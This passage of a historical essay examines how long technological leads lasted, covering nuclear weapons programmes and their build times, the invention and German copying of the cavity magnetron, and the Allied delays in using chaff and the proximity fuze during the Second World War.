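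Pakistan reportedly received much more, a detailed Chinese design for a bomb that had already worked in a test. Pakistan still needed several years to master one part of the design. One American official compared such a design to a recipe, which does not guarantee that a cook's first cake will succeed. Dennis cites news reports that China also gave Pakistan enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, which would have removed the hardest step. According to Hymans, Pakistan did not have usable weapons until 1990.

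MacKenzie and Spinardi admit, however, that as far as they could tell in 1995, every country after the United States had succeeded with its first test, which is hard to explain if only experience can teach people to make a bomb. France and China succeeded without much personal contact with anyone who had designed one. MacKenzie and Spinardi also do not rule out that people willing to take short cuts could make a crude weapon fairly quickly. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a programme but does not stop it.

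These skills become less scarce as engineers gradually build them into equipment. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine. A lead that rests on tacit knowledge therefore shrinks once others can buy equipment that replaces that knowledge.

The lack of tacit knowledge probably delayed the Soviet project more in the factories than in the design office, because spies could send a description of the bomb but not experienced operators for a plutonium reactor.

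### How long each country took

Hymans found that build times became longer, although they should have become shorter if later countries had benefited steadily from earlier ones. The table below gives his starting dates and build times for the nine countries that succeeded after the United States. The last two columns, calculated from his figures with the formula for a lead, show how many years after the United States each country had a bomb and how many of those years came from starting later.

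| Country | Project began | Build time (years) | Years behind the United States | Years due to a later start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 3 | – | – |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Britain | 1946 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| France | 1954 | 6 | 15 | 12 |
| China | 1955 | 9 | 19 | 13 |
| Israel | 1958 | 15 | 28 | 16 |
| India | 1964 | 10 | 29 | 22 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 18 | 45 | 30 |
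| South Africa | 1974 | 5 | 34 | 32 |
| North Korea | 1980 | 29 | 64 | 38 |

No country has matched the three years that the United States needed, although the Americans were the only ones who had to start without knowing that a bomb would work. Hymans puts the average at about seven years for successful projects that began before 1970 and about 17 for those that began later:

- before 1970: (3 + 4 + 6 + 6 + 9 + 15 + 10) ÷ 7 = 7.6 years
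- from 1970: (18 + 5 + 29) ÷ 3 = 17.3 years

The later average comes from only three countries, and South Africa was faster than all but two of the early countries. The success rate is stronger evidence of a slowdown. All seven projects from before 1970 produced a bomb, but only three of the ten that began between 1970 and 2010 did. Libya gave up after 33 years, Yugoslavia after 13, Brazil after 12, Iraq after 9, South Korea after 8 and Syria after 6. Hymans dates Iran's project to 1985 and left its result open. Iran was still not one of the nine nuclear powers in March 2026.

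Forecasters were slow to notice the change. American officials, who had predicted the Soviet bomb later than it came, expected an Iranian bomb too early. Hymans (2012) writes in *Botching the Bomb* that most official American and Israeli estimates in the 1990s were that Iran would have a bomb by 2000. Officials later moved the date to 2005, then to 2010 and then to 2015.

In every row of the table, starting later accounts for more than half of the gap with the United States, so the long gaps mostly reflect when governments decided they wanted a bomb.

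### When a country counts as having the bomb

Build times also depend on what counts as success. Hymans (2010), in *When Does a State Become a “Nuclear Weapon State”?*, compares the traditional standard, a successful nuclear test, with a newer one, having enough fissile material for a bomb. He prefers the test because a release of several kilotons of energy is hard to dispute, but he accepts that a country can have a bomb without testing it. The United States had not tested the kind of bomb it dropped on Hiroshima.

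The choice matters most for North Korea. In 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea had one and possibly two weapons, made with plutonium produced before 1992. By that standard North Korea took about 12 years rather than 29. But its first test, in 2006, probably released less than one kiloton, which Hymans takes as proof that the CIA had mistaken material for a weapon. India's 1974 test released perhaps 2 to 4 kilotons, and Indian scientists thought they needed another test before the armed forces could have a bomb. If India succeeded only with its tests of May 1998, it took 34 years instead of 10.

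Counting North Korea's project as 12 years lowers the average for the later projects to 11.7, and counting India's as 34 years raises the average for the early ones to 11. Making both changes would remove nearly all of the slowdown among successful projects, but it would judge North Korea by a lenient standard and India by a strict one. If we apply either standard to both countries, the later projects are still slower on average.

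Other historians' dates make less difference. MacKenzie and Spinardi have Israel finishing in about 1968 after 11 years, while Hymans has it finishing in 1973 after 15. MacKenzie and Spinardi also give South Africa eight years instead of five. Using their dates would change the two averages to about 7 and 18.

### Why the later projects were slower

Hymans blames the way political leaders managed their scientists. A bomb project needs thousands of skilled people to cooperate, report problems honestly and use their own judgement. In his view, a leader who threatens them or sets impossible deadlines makes them cynical and wastes their work, and in a country with weak institutions nobody can stop him. Most of the early projects were in countries with professional civil services, unlike most of the later ones.

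His best example is Iraq. In the mid-1980s Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over a project that had been making progress. In 1987 he asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led the work on centrifuges, when the first one would run. Obeidi thought it would take two years, but he was afraid and said one. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and the expensive rotor cracked on its first run. Kamel also made scientists repeat work that others had finished, and bought equipment abroad so openly that foreign governments noticed. By the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had spent ten years and a billion dollars without making any weapons-grade uranium.

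China is Hymans's main contrast. Mao Zedong pushed hard for the bomb, but Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project, had enough freedom to let the scientists work. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs, 2013), a review of Hymans's book, calls Nie an organisational "genius". China was extremely poor at the time, while Iraq and Libya had plenty of oil money, so wealth does not explain the difference.

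The Soviet project fits this theory less well. Beria threatened his staff with prison, and they still finished in four years. In response, Hymans cites Holloway's observation that Soviet physicists kept much of their professional independence inside Beria's system. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because after any success one can conclude that the scientists must have had enough independence. Hymans himself says the quality of a state's institutions is difficult to measure precisely.

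Reviewers admired the book, but not all of them were convinced. In McAllister, Chase and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (2013), Matthew Fuhrmann wanted more attention to rival explanations, and Gaurav Kampani doubted that bad leadership had caused the failures.

Hymans doubts that the Non-Proliferation Treaty caused the slowdown, although it came into force in March 1970, exactly where he divides earlier projects from later ones. He argues that the treaty became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, when governments lengthened the lists of controlled exports and inspectors became much more thorough. By then the slowdown had lasted at least twenty years. He also doubts that air strikes explain it. Israel's attack on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 led Saddam to commit himself to a bomb project, although its attack on a Syrian reactor in 2007 seems to have set Syria back badly.

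Hymans thinks leaders lost interest in the bomb because their projects were going badly, rather than the projects failing because leaders had little interest. In his book, he counts only countries that had decided to build a bomb, and he notes that France had one within six years even though several of its prime ministers tried to ignore that decision. Most of the later countries also had nuclear experience. Unlike the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, they had run a research reactor for years before they began their bomb projects.

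American pressure is harder to dismiss. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that since the late 1970s the threat of sanctions has rarely stopped existing projects but has deterred countries from starting new ones. Brown University's *Nicholas Miller* reports that he found countries were more likely to do without the bomb the more they depended on the United States. South Korea and Taiwan had already started projects when they held back. If Miller is right about dependence, at least one project that Hymans counts as a failure may have ended because the United States was a valuable ally.

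Another possible reason for the longer build times follows from Miller's argument. The countries that the United States could deter included allies with good universities and competent governments, which would probably have built a bomb quickly. Michael Chase, another reviewer in the roundtable, names South Korea and Japan as countries likely to succeed if they tried. The countries that went ahead were more often isolated and badly governed. The average build time could therefore rise even if the bomb was getting easier for any given country to make.

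This selection effect probably explains much of the fall in the success rate, while bad management explains why Iraq and Libya did so badly with the money they had. Neither is evidence that the technology itself became harder.

### The centrifuge made enrichment cheaper

Uranium enrichment became much easier. Centrifuges, which the Manhattan Project had tried and given up, were working well by the 1960s. The nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), says the American wartime enrichment plant used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. Two decades later, he says, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that would fit in a school cafeteria and enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. Such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014, whereas the Oak Ridge enrichment plants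 cost about $15 billion in 2016 prices and had produced enough uranium for one bomb by August 1945.

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Kemp concludes that nearly all states could now develop a basic centrifuge without foreign help. He studied about twenty national programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with very modest staff and equipment. He explains that the machines stayed much the same while ordinary manufacturing improved.

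Other countries got their centrifuges from abroad. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces the technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and from there to Libya, Iran and North Korea, which bought it from the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan. The purchase did not help Libya, where inspectors in 2003 found much of Khan's equipment still in its packing crates.

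Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. Most of the failed projects began in those decades. He and Hymans reach opposite conclusions about how worried governments should be, but their evidence is compatible. Kemp counts countries that made centrifuges work, including Italy and Sweden, which never built a bomb. Hymans counts countries that wanted a bomb, many of which could not run a research project well. Kemp accepts that running the project is still the hard part, but he sees it as the limiting factor only in Libya and possibly Iraq.

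### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union was nine months behind the United States in testing a hydrogen bomb if its August 1953 bomb counts as one, or three years behind if only its November 1955 test does. Either gap is shorter than the four years between their first atomic bombs. The table uses OSTI's dates for the other countries and the later date for the Soviet Union.

| Country | Years behind the US, fission bomb | Years behind the US, hydrogen bomb | Years from its own fission bomb to its hydrogen bomb |
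|---|---|---|---|
| United States | – | – | 7.3 |
| Soviet Union | 4.1 | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| Britain | 7.2 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| China | 19.3 | 14.6 | 2.7 |
| France | 14.6 | 15.8 | 8.5 |

The Soviet Union lagged the United States by less time with the hydrogen bomb than with the atomic bomb, even though espionage was much less useful. The ideas that Fuchs passed on in 1948 were misleading, and the Americans did not find a workable design until early 1951. But the Soviet Union had physicists working on fusion by 1948, and by 1952 it also had a weapons laboratory, reactors and a trained workforce, hardly any of which it had in August 1945. Almost none of the American lead in hydrogen bombs therefore came from a late Soviet start, which had accounted for three of the four years in the atomic bomb race.

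A hydrogen bomb was still much harder to design than an atomic bomb. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment thought their atomic bomb did not need a test, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing.

China went from its first atomic bomb to its first hydrogen bomb in 32 months, faster than any other country. France took three times as long, although it also knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible and had more nuclear experience than China, having had an atomic bomb since 1960. The Chinese government may have wanted the weapon more. Mao had pushed hard for the Chinese programme, while nuclear weapons faced significant political opposition in France. Hymans cites the first French atomic bomb as a sign that scientists can succeed without strong government support, but France's slow progress to a hydrogen bomb suggests that such support may save several years.

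## Radar: invented in several countries, then led by the cavity magnetron

Eight countries developed radar independently, without help from spies, between 1934 and 1939: Britain, Germany, the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan, France, Italy and the Netherlands. Most of them worked in secret and knew little about the others' work. Britain gained a real lead only in 1940, with the cavity magnetron, and stayed ahead of Germany for about three years.

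Several countries invented radar at about the same time, partly because radio was already a large industry and engineers could buy most of the parts. Rudolf Kühnhold, a scientist in the German navy, ordered his first transmitting tubes from the Dutch company Philips and tried them in March 1934. Telefunken, Germany's leading radio firm, had turned down his project because one of its engineers thought it utopian. *The Cavity Magnetron* (Blanchard, Galati and van Genderen, 2013) describes several other early trials. In August 1934 an American army engineer tested a radio detector on ships entering New York Bay. The French engineer Henri Gutton had proposed an obstacle detector for ships that April, and the liner *Normandie* carried one on sea trials from mid-1935. Gutton did not know of Christian Hülsmeyer, a German who had patented a simple ship detector in 1904.

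In Britain, Robert Watson-Watt suggested radar to a government committee on air defence in 1935, according to Physics World's *How Britain was saved by radar*. On 26 February that year (Grant, 2024), he detected an aircraft near Daventry from the radio waves it reflected.

### Chain Home

Britain's advantage at the start of the war came from organisation. By 1939 it had a line of radar stations, Chain Home, along its southern and eastern coasts. Redhead (2001), in *The Invention of the Cavity Magnetron and Its Introduction into Canada*, writes that the stations could detect an aircraft at 15,000 feet from about 150 miles away. They used wavelengths of 10 to 13 metres and measured direction badly, with errors of up to 12 degrees. At 100 miles, an error that large would place an aircraft about 21 miles to one side. German sets were more refined. The naval Seetakt used a wavelength of 80 centimetres,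 and the Würzburg, which guided anti-aircraft guns, used about 55.

The British made up for this with a reporting system. Stations telephoned their readings to a room at Fighter Command's headquarters, where staff compared reports from neighbouring stations and worked out one position for each group of aircraft. They passed these positions to operations rooms, whose controllers directed the fighters by radio. By the Battle of Britain in the summer of 1940, the air force had made radar part of its whole system of defence. The Germans would have learned very little about how to build such a system from a captured Chain Home set.

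### Why short waves mattered

Chain Home's long waves needed huge antennas, which could not go into an aircraft. A rough rule shows how much shorter waves help:

**beam width in degrees = 70 × wavelength ÷ antenna width**

At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, an antenna 90 centimetres wide produces a beam of about 8 degrees. British airborne radar in 1939 used a wavelength of 1.5 metres, 15 times as long, so it would have needed an antenna 13.5 metres wide to produce the same beam. That is more than the wingspan of a Spitfire.

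Aircraft could not carry such an antenna, so the early airborne sets had very broad beams, and much of their energy hit the ground. The ground's echo was far stronger than an aircraft's and drowned out the echoes from everything farther away than the ground directly below. A night fighter at 4,000 metres therefore could not detect anything by radar beyond 4 kilometres. A narrow beam pointing forwards would avoid the problem.

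Ordinary radio tubes lost power rapidly at wavelengths below about 1.5 metres, because the electrons inside took too long to cross from one electrode to another. At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, the current goes through three billion cycles a second. In 1939 Mark Oliphant's physics group at the University of Birmingham set out to build a tube that would deliver a kilowatt at 10 centimetres.

### The cavity magnetron

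Most of Oliphant's group worked on the klystron, a recent American tube that sends a beam of electrons through hollow metal chambers. John Randall and Henry Boot were building detectors and needed a source of short waves to test them. In one afternoon in November 1939 they worked out how to combine the klystron's chambers with an older device, the magnetron, in which a magnet makes electrons circle a heated cathode.

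They drilled six cavities into a copper block around the cathode. Electrons sweeping past the openings make currents in the cavities oscillate, much as blowing across the neck of a bottle makes the air inside vibrate. The size of the cavities sets the wavelength. The copper block also formed the wall of the vacuum tube, so it was easy to cool and the poles of the magnet could sit close together.

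On 21 February 1940 John Randall and Harry Boot's first cavity magnetron produced 400 watts at 9.8 centimetres, about a hundred times as much as earlier sources at that wavelength. But they had sealed it with wax, and it needed a vacuum pump and a large electromagnet. Eric Megaw, at the General Electric Company (GEC) in Wembley, turned it into a sealed tube that needed no pump and used a small permanent magnet, so an aircraft could carry it. He also ran it in very short pulses at high voltage.

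French research contributed a good deal to Megaw's tube. Gutton had found that a large oxide-coated cathode lasted longer and gave more power, and his colleague Maurice Ponte brought samples to Wembley in early May 1940, days before Germany invaded France. Ponte did not learn about the cavities. Megaw put the French type of cathode into the British tube, and by August he had a version that produced 10 kilowatts.

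Others had built cavity magnetrons before Randall and Boot, who almost certainly did not know about this earlier work. The table combines figures from Blanchard and colleagues and from Redhead. Peak power is the power during a pulse, which can be far higher than a tube could sustain continuously, so peak and continuous figures are not directly comparable.

| Date | Place | Wavelength | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
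| 1936–37 | Leningrad | 9 or 10 cm | 300 W continuous |
| April 1939 | Japan | 10 cm | 500 W continuous |
| February 1940 | Birmingham | 9.8 cm | 400 W continuous |
| August 1940 | GEC, Wembley | about 10 cm | 10 kW peak |
| September 1940 | GEC, Wembley | 10 cm | 100 kW peak |
| May 1941 | Birmingham | 10 cm | 1,000 kW peak |

Britain built its first working cavity magnetron more than two years after the Soviet Union and ten months after Japan. Its lead was in making magnetrons that could be produced in factories and carried in aircraft. According to a lecture published by the IET, a British engineering institution, in 1939 nobody had a compact tube that could produce 10-kilowatt pulses at centimetre wavelengths and was ready for mass production.

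### Why the earlier magnetrons did not give the same lead

The two Soviet engineers, Alekseev and Malairov, could not raise their tube's power without burning out the cathode, a problem Gutton later solved. The tube also had to sit inside a chamber with a vacuum pump running. Redhead finds no sign that the Soviet Union used it in any radar.

Japan came closer to matching the British magnetron. By 1941 the Japan Radio Company had a metal prototype with a permanent magnet, very like the first tubes from British factories. The company made few because it lacked magnet material and manufacturing capacity. Shigeru Nakajima, one of the Japanese designers, saw the British tube in London's Science Museum in 1953 and at first could not tell it from his own.

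The idea was known in Germany too. Redhead writes that Germany did no work on cavity magnetrons before the war, but Wilhelm Engberg of Telefunken applied for a patent on one in November 1938. In *A secret report by Hackenberg on the cavity magnetron*, Bernard Lovell, the physicist who later led work on Britain's bombing radar, recalls a conversation in the 1970s with Otto Hachenberg, a former Telefunken engineer. Hachenberg told him, some thirty years after the events, that the firm had known about the magnetron but that Hitler had ordered its engineers to carry on with the equipment they already had. Lovell learned the source of that knowledge only after Hachenberg's death, when he received a secret report that Hachenberg had written in 1943. To his astonishment, it described the magnetron as a copy of a Russian patent.

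Britain nearly stopped its work on centimetre waves too. In 1940, with German armies approaching Paris, the head of its radar research establishment received an order to assign all his staff to existing radar sets. His deputy persuaded him to let a small group continue the centimetre-wave work. The British lead therefore owed as much to good luck and a capable manufacturer as to the invention.

### The Tizard Mission

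Britain gave the magnetron to the United States seven months after the first test. Britain needed American factories because it was fighting Germany, which controlled most of Europe's industry. Henry Tizard, a scientific adviser to the government, proposed exchanging Britain's military secrets for help with research and production. Churchill approved the mission on 9 August 1940, and most of its members sailed from Liverpool later that month with GEC's magnetron number 12 and a metal box of documents.

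They showed the tube to American officials on 19 September, in the Washington apartment of Alfred Loomis, who chaired the government's committee on microwaves. After talking to Loomis, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wrote in his diary that the Americans could now start "two years ahead of where we were".

Bell Telephone Laboratories tested the magnetron on 6 October and found that it produced about 15 kilowatts. Its engineers became suspicious when an X-ray showed eight cavities, because the British drawings showed six. Megaw explained by telephone that he had changed the design and forgotten to update the drawings. By 2 December, less than eleven weeks after the meeting in Loomis's apartment, Bell had delivered five working copies. Bell was unusually well prepared because its experts included Arthur Samuel, who had patented a four-cavity magnetron in 1934. Northern Electric in Canada,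 where nobody had experience with such tubes, delivered satisfactory ones in early February 1941.

Copies of the magnetron went to the new Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to Brittain (1985), the laboratory grew from about 30 people to nearly 4,000 and built magnetrons into more than 100 radar systems. Brittain puts American wartime spending on radar at over $2 billion. That is more than the $1.83 billion the country had spent on the atomic bomb by August 1945. Redhead and the Imperial War Museums both estimate that the Allies made well over a million magnetrons.

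The exchange ended Britain's lead over the United States after about nine months, but it increased the Allies' lead over Germany. It also let the Allies share improvements quickly. In September 1941 a Birmingham physicist found that connecting alternate segments of the copper block kept the wavelength steadier and raised efficiency, in one test from 12% to 55%. Oliphant, who was in the United States, passed this on, and American and Canadian factories adopted the change immediately.

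### Whether to fly H2S over Germany

The British first used the magnetron where the Germans were unlikely to capture one. It was harder to decide whether to use it in H2S, a radar that showed a bomber's crew a rough map of the ground, even at night or through cloud. Bombers would carry H2S deep into Germany, and some would certainly crash. An explosive charge could wreck most of the set, but the magnetron was a solid block of copper and would probably survive.

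Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, wanted H2S to use a klystron, which the Germans already knew about. In tests the klystron gave a twentieth to a thirtieth of the magnetron's power, and the radar detected a town from 10 miles away instead of 35. By August 1942 the designers had gone back to the magnetron, according to Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections*.

Some American scientists opposed the plan. Lovell recalls in a Web of Stories interview that they thought the magnetron could win the war and feared that Germany would turn it against the Allies. A delegation that included the physicist Isidor Rabi told the British that H2S had not worked when the Americans tried to reproduce it. Lovell also remembers a condition that the magnetron not be flown over enemy territory until the Russians held the line of the Volga. Churchill released it for use in bombers in September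 1942.

Lovell estimates in *My paper on the story of the magnetron* that the belief in secrecy delayed the equipment by six months. He thinks the delay hardly mattered to the bombers, which had other navigation aids, but that patrol aircraft with the new radar could have saved nearly a million tons of merchant shipping from submarines. German submarines had receivers that could detect 1.5-metre radar but not 10-centimetre waves. Lovell calls the shipping figure "just calculation". It also assumes that the Germans would have taken as long to notice the new wavelength as they actually did, though earlier use over Germany might have alerted them sooner.

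### The crash near Rotterdam

Bombers first used H2S in an attack on Hamburg on 30 January 1943. Three nights later the Germans shot down a Stirling bomber near Rotterdam and recovered its H2S set, because the explosive charge had failed to go off. A committee of officers, engineers and scientists met in Berlin on 22 February to study what they called the Rotterdam apparatus. *The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology* (Bauer, 2009) follows the committee's work through more than 500 pages of minutes.

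Redhead says that the find astonished the Germans, while Hachenberg, who collected the wreckage, told Lovell that he was not particularly surprised. Both may be right, because Telefunken knew the principle but the air force did not know that its enemy had made the tube powerful and light enough for a bomber. The wreck showed that this was feasible and gave the Germans a sample to copy.

The committee ordered copies of H2S and receivers to detect the new radar. The receivers were easier to build because they did not need a magnetron. They could also work at long range, because they picked up the radar's signal after a one-way trip, while the radar itself had to detect an echo. The main German model, Naxos, entered service in about September 1943. A Naxos set on a test tower found the direction of bombers 180 to 200 kilometres away. In July 1944 British signals officers recommended that crews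 keep H2S switched off until they were within 40 miles of enemy territory.

Copying the magnetron itself took weeks. By 17 March the committee had compared a German tube with a British one, and Bauer infers from this that Telefunken had already made and tested a complete copy. Telefunken had certainly delivered four copies by 19 May. On 1 June the committee saw the first copied radar set, which was nearly finished. Within three weeks engineers had tried a set, still made mostly of captured British parts, on top of a Berlin bunker and in the air.

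Germany's own version, Berlin A, was half the size of H2S and 60% lighter. About 35 had reached the forces by 1 July 1944. Measured from the Birmingham test of 21 February 1940, the British lead was:

| Event in Germany | Date | Months after the Birmingham test |
|---|---|---|
| Capture of a magnetron | 2 February 1943 | 35 |
| First copied magnetron (Bauer's inference) | by 17 March 1943 | 37 |
| First copied H2S set shown | 1 June 1943 | 39 |
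| Naxos receivers in service | September 1943 | about 43 |
| About 35 Berlin A sets delivered | by 1 July 1944 | 52 |

The formula for a lead shows where the 37 months came from. Randall and Boot needed about three months from their design to their first test. The German committee first met about 39 months after they had settled the design, and had a copy about a month later:

39 + 1 − 3 = 37 months

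Nearly all of the lead in magnetrons therefore came from Germany's late start. The lead in finished bombing radars was much shorter. H2S first flew in April 1942, and a German copy had flown by 22 June 1943, 14 months later. The delivery of 35 German Berlin A sets came 17 months after the first British raid with H2S.

### Copies without enough factories

The Germans found it much harder to make magnetrons in quantity than to copy one. In June 1943 they were producing about six a week, half at Telefunken and half at the Sanitas Works, which normally made X-ray equipment. Bombing destroyed the Sanitas workshop around September, and Telefunken then managed only about five a month. The committee told engineers to stop unnecessary tests so that the remaining tubes would last. Good magnets, other tubes and measuring instruments were also scarce, and making a single experimental tube could hold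 up a production line for a day.

The Allies had meanwhile moved on to 3-centimetre waves, which produced a sharper picture of a city. American bombers carried such a radar from October 1943, and British bombers used theirs over Berlin the following month. The Germans captured an American set and were testing a rebuilt one by April 1944, about six months after the Americans began using it. But Bauer knows of only about three German 3-centimetre radars by the end of the war.

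Blanchard and colleagues think that the Allied lead over German radar soon reached two or three years. Bomber Command judged in late 1945 that the Germans had been starting to close the gap and could have made great progress with another year. Bauer argues that Germany had finally closed it. This is a fair judgement of what German engineers knew, but hardly of what equipment the forces had. Bauer estimates that Germany made up to 1,000 of its main copied magnetron and about 500 Berlin radars, of which perhaps 100 were operational when the war ended. The Allies had made about a thousand times as many magnetrons.

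## Holding back chaff and the proximity fuze for fear of copying

Britain lost the secret of the magnetron on its second H2S raid over Germany, but German factories still could not make magnetrons in large numbers. A simpler device is much easier to copy. If an enemy can copy it as soon as he has seen it work, the country that has it must choose between using it and keeping its lead.

The Allies faced this choice with chaff, metal strips that fill radar screens with false echoes, and with the proximity fuze, a small radio device that explodes a shell when it nears its target. They held back chaff for 15 months and kept the fuze from their armies in Europe for almost two years. Delaying chaff was mostly a mistake, but the case for holding back the fuze was much better.

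### Strips of foil

A metal strip half as long as a radar's wavelength resonates with the radar's waves and returns a strong echo. The British cut strips of paper backed with aluminium foil to 27 centimetres to match Germany's Würzburg radar, and packed them in one-pound bundles. A few bombers dropping these bundles could create so many echoes that a radar operator could not pick out the aircraft.

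British scientists had thought of this before the war. In 1937 Gerald Touch suggested hanging wires from balloons or parachutes, and the physicist R. V. Jones suggested dropping pieces of foil. Joan Curran, at the main radar research establishment, worked out a practical version in early 1942. One early plan called for sheets the size of a notebook page, which could also serve as propaganda leaflets.

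By then British bombers badly needed protection. Germany had built a belt of radar stations from Denmark down its western frontier. Each station guided a night fighter towards any bomber that crossed its area. British analysts estimated that night fighters shot down about 1% of the bombers sent out at the beginning of 1942 and more than 3.5% by the summer.

The heads of the British armed forces approved the use of chaff on 27 April 1942. They knew Germany could copy it, but they were thinking mainly of anti-aircraft guns, and chaff hardly affected the radar that aimed British guns at the time. Then Lord Cherwell pointed out that it might also blind the radar in British night fighters. *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961), the official history of the bombing, explains that this was enough to get the permission withdrawn.

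Caution made some sense that month. On the night of 3 May German bombers burned much of the centre of Exeter, in one of a series of raids on historic towns. *The Dwindling Threat*, a chapter of the official history of Britain's air defences, estimates that the Germans aimed about 1,500 tons of bombs at such towns in May and June. But the German force was small and wearing out. At the end of May, Britain sent more than a thousand bombers to Cologne, and Germany replied the next night by sending 80 or 90 crews to Canterbury. The Germans lost about 40 aircraft in 14 of these raids and another 27 in four raids at the end of July. They made only one more sizeable night attack on Britain that year.

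### The argument over chaff

The secret of chaff became common gossip in the air force and even inspired a cartoon in the *Daily Mirror*. Officials decided to spread a rumour that the trials had failed. In October 1942 air intelligence reported that it was "certain" that the Germans fully understood the principle.

Henry Tizard thought this settled the matter and that the bombers should use chaff at once. Sholto Douglas, who commanded the British fighters, still worried about their radar. Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, had the most to gain, but he sent a deputy to the decisive meeting on 4 November. The deputy did not press for chaff, and suggested that large numbers of bombers arriving close together were already confusing the German defences. Tizard was not there, and those present postponed chaff again. Webster and Frankland find Harris's apparent indifference hard to explain,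 since he wrote in his memoirs that by 1942 he had been certain the time had come to use chaff.

In March 1943 the Air Staff, the air force's central planners, worked out how many bombers chaff might save. They blamed night fighters for 70% of the losses and guns for 30%. They thought radar guided about half of the successful fighters and two-thirds of the successful guns. The shares of all losses that depended on radar were therefore:

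- night fighters: 0.7 × ½ = 35%
- guns: 0.3 × ⅔ = 20%

The Air Staff expected chaff to save 35% of the bombers that Germany was shooting down. Webster and Frankland object that this estimate assumes radar-guided fighters and guns would achieve nothing. On these figures, though, that assumption would put the saving at 55%, so the Air Staff's estimate was less extreme than the objection suggests.

A conference on 2 April recommended using chaff from 1 May. Those attending also learned that the factories had made too few strips, and in the wrong size, and that a machine for dropping them automatically was 18 months away. The service chiefs then postponed the use of chaff until after the invasion of Sicily. By June even Cherwell thought the time to use it was approaching, although he did not want to endanger operations in the Mediterranean.

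Herbert Morrison, the minister responsible for civil defence, raised the last objection because he feared new raids on British cities. Charles Portal, the head of the air force, told him on 15 July that the German bomber force was "weak, badly trained and fully extended". Churchill said the question was too technical for the cabinet and took responsibility for the decision himself.

### Hamburg and the cost of waiting

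British crews first dropped chaff over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943, one bundle a minute from each aircraft. German searchlights wandered about the sky and the guns fired at random. Only 12 of the 791 bombers (1.5%) failed to return. The raids on Hamburg over the next ten days killed about 40,000 people.

Losses did not stay so low. The table compares Bomber Command's main raids in the months before and after chaff, using Webster and Frankland's figures.

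| | Before chaff (March to July 1943) | With chaff (24 July to mid-November 1943) |
|---|---|---|
| Major raids | 43 | 33 |
| Aircraft sent | 18,506 | 17,021 |
| Failed to return | 872 (4.7%) | 695 (4.1%) |
| Returned damaged | 11.5% | 6.6% |

The share of bombers that failed to return fell by only 13%, far less than the Air Staff had hoped, partly because the Germans adapted. Their ground controllers could still see where the chaff was thickest, so they sent fighters there to look for bombers by the light of fires and searchlights.

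The later raids also often went deeper into Germany, which gave the fighters more time, but many of the targets had fewer guns than the Ruhr. Webster and Frankland think losses would have risen without chaff. As evidence, they note that Mosquito losses rose while heavy bomber losses fell. Mosquitoes were fast light bombers that flew too far apart to shelter in a cloud of strips.

Portal estimated that chaff would have saved 230 bombers between 1 April and mid-July 1943, and the service chiefs put the number at 286. Portal was counting 682 lost bombers, while another count gave 858. Both estimates therefore come to about a third of the losses. If chaff had saved only 13%, the numbers would be:

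- 0.13 × 682 = about 90 bombers
- 0.13 × 858 = about 110 bombers

The last three and a half months of delay therefore led to the loss of about 90 to 290 bombers, most with seven men on board. These figures exclude losses in the previous 11 months, when the force was smaller but radar-guided fighters were already shooting down many of its aircraft.

The delay gave Britain very little protection. Portal calculated that chaff would have saved Germany 16 bombers over the same period. German crews first dropped their own strips over Britain on 7 October 1943, less than 11 weeks after Hamburg, and used them again in raids on London in early 1944. They still suffered heavy losses because they were few and faced many British fighters. German crews had more success at the Italian port of Bari in December 1943, where the strips deceived Allied radar. Webster and Frankland nevertheless judge that Germany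 made little effective use of chaff anywhere.

The best defence of the delay is that it gave Britain time to replace its older radar. German strips were 80 centimetres long, about half the wavelength of the early British airborne sets, and would have disrupted the new 10-centimetre sets much less. But this argument weakened each month as the new sets reached the squadrons.

### Germany and Japan had chaff too

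Germany developed chaff independently of Britain and tested it in about 1942, naming it Düppel after the estate where the tests took place. According to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*, the Germans did not pursue the idea because they feared that Britain would use it against German radar. Each side held chaff back for at least a year, although the other already understood it.

Japan did not hold back its own version of chaff, strips called *giman-shi*, or "deceiving paper", developed by the naval officer Sudo Hajime. Japanese aircraft were using them at night over the Solomon Islands by the middle of 1943, though a shortage of aluminium kept them from using more. Japan's independent invention is further evidence that secrecy could not have kept chaff a British monopoly for long, because anyone who understood radar could think of it and the materials were ordinary.

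### The proximity fuze

The proximity fuze was much harder to make than chaff. Gunners had previously set each shell to explode after a fixed time, so they had to predict where the aircraft would be. By one estimate, British guns at the start of the Blitz fired 20,000 shells for every aircraft they shot down.

A shell with the new fuze carried a tiny radio transmitter, which sent out waves about 1.5 metres long. Near an aircraft, some of the waves bounced back and mixed with the outgoing ones. The returning waves alternately strengthened and weakened the transmitter's current, completing one cycle each time the distance closed by half a wavelength, or 0.75 metres. If shell and aircraft were approaching each other at 500 metres a second, the current varied at:

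500 ÷ 0.75 = about 670 cycles a second

The fuze amplified this signal. When it became strong enough, which meant that the aircraft was close, an electronic switch set off the shell.

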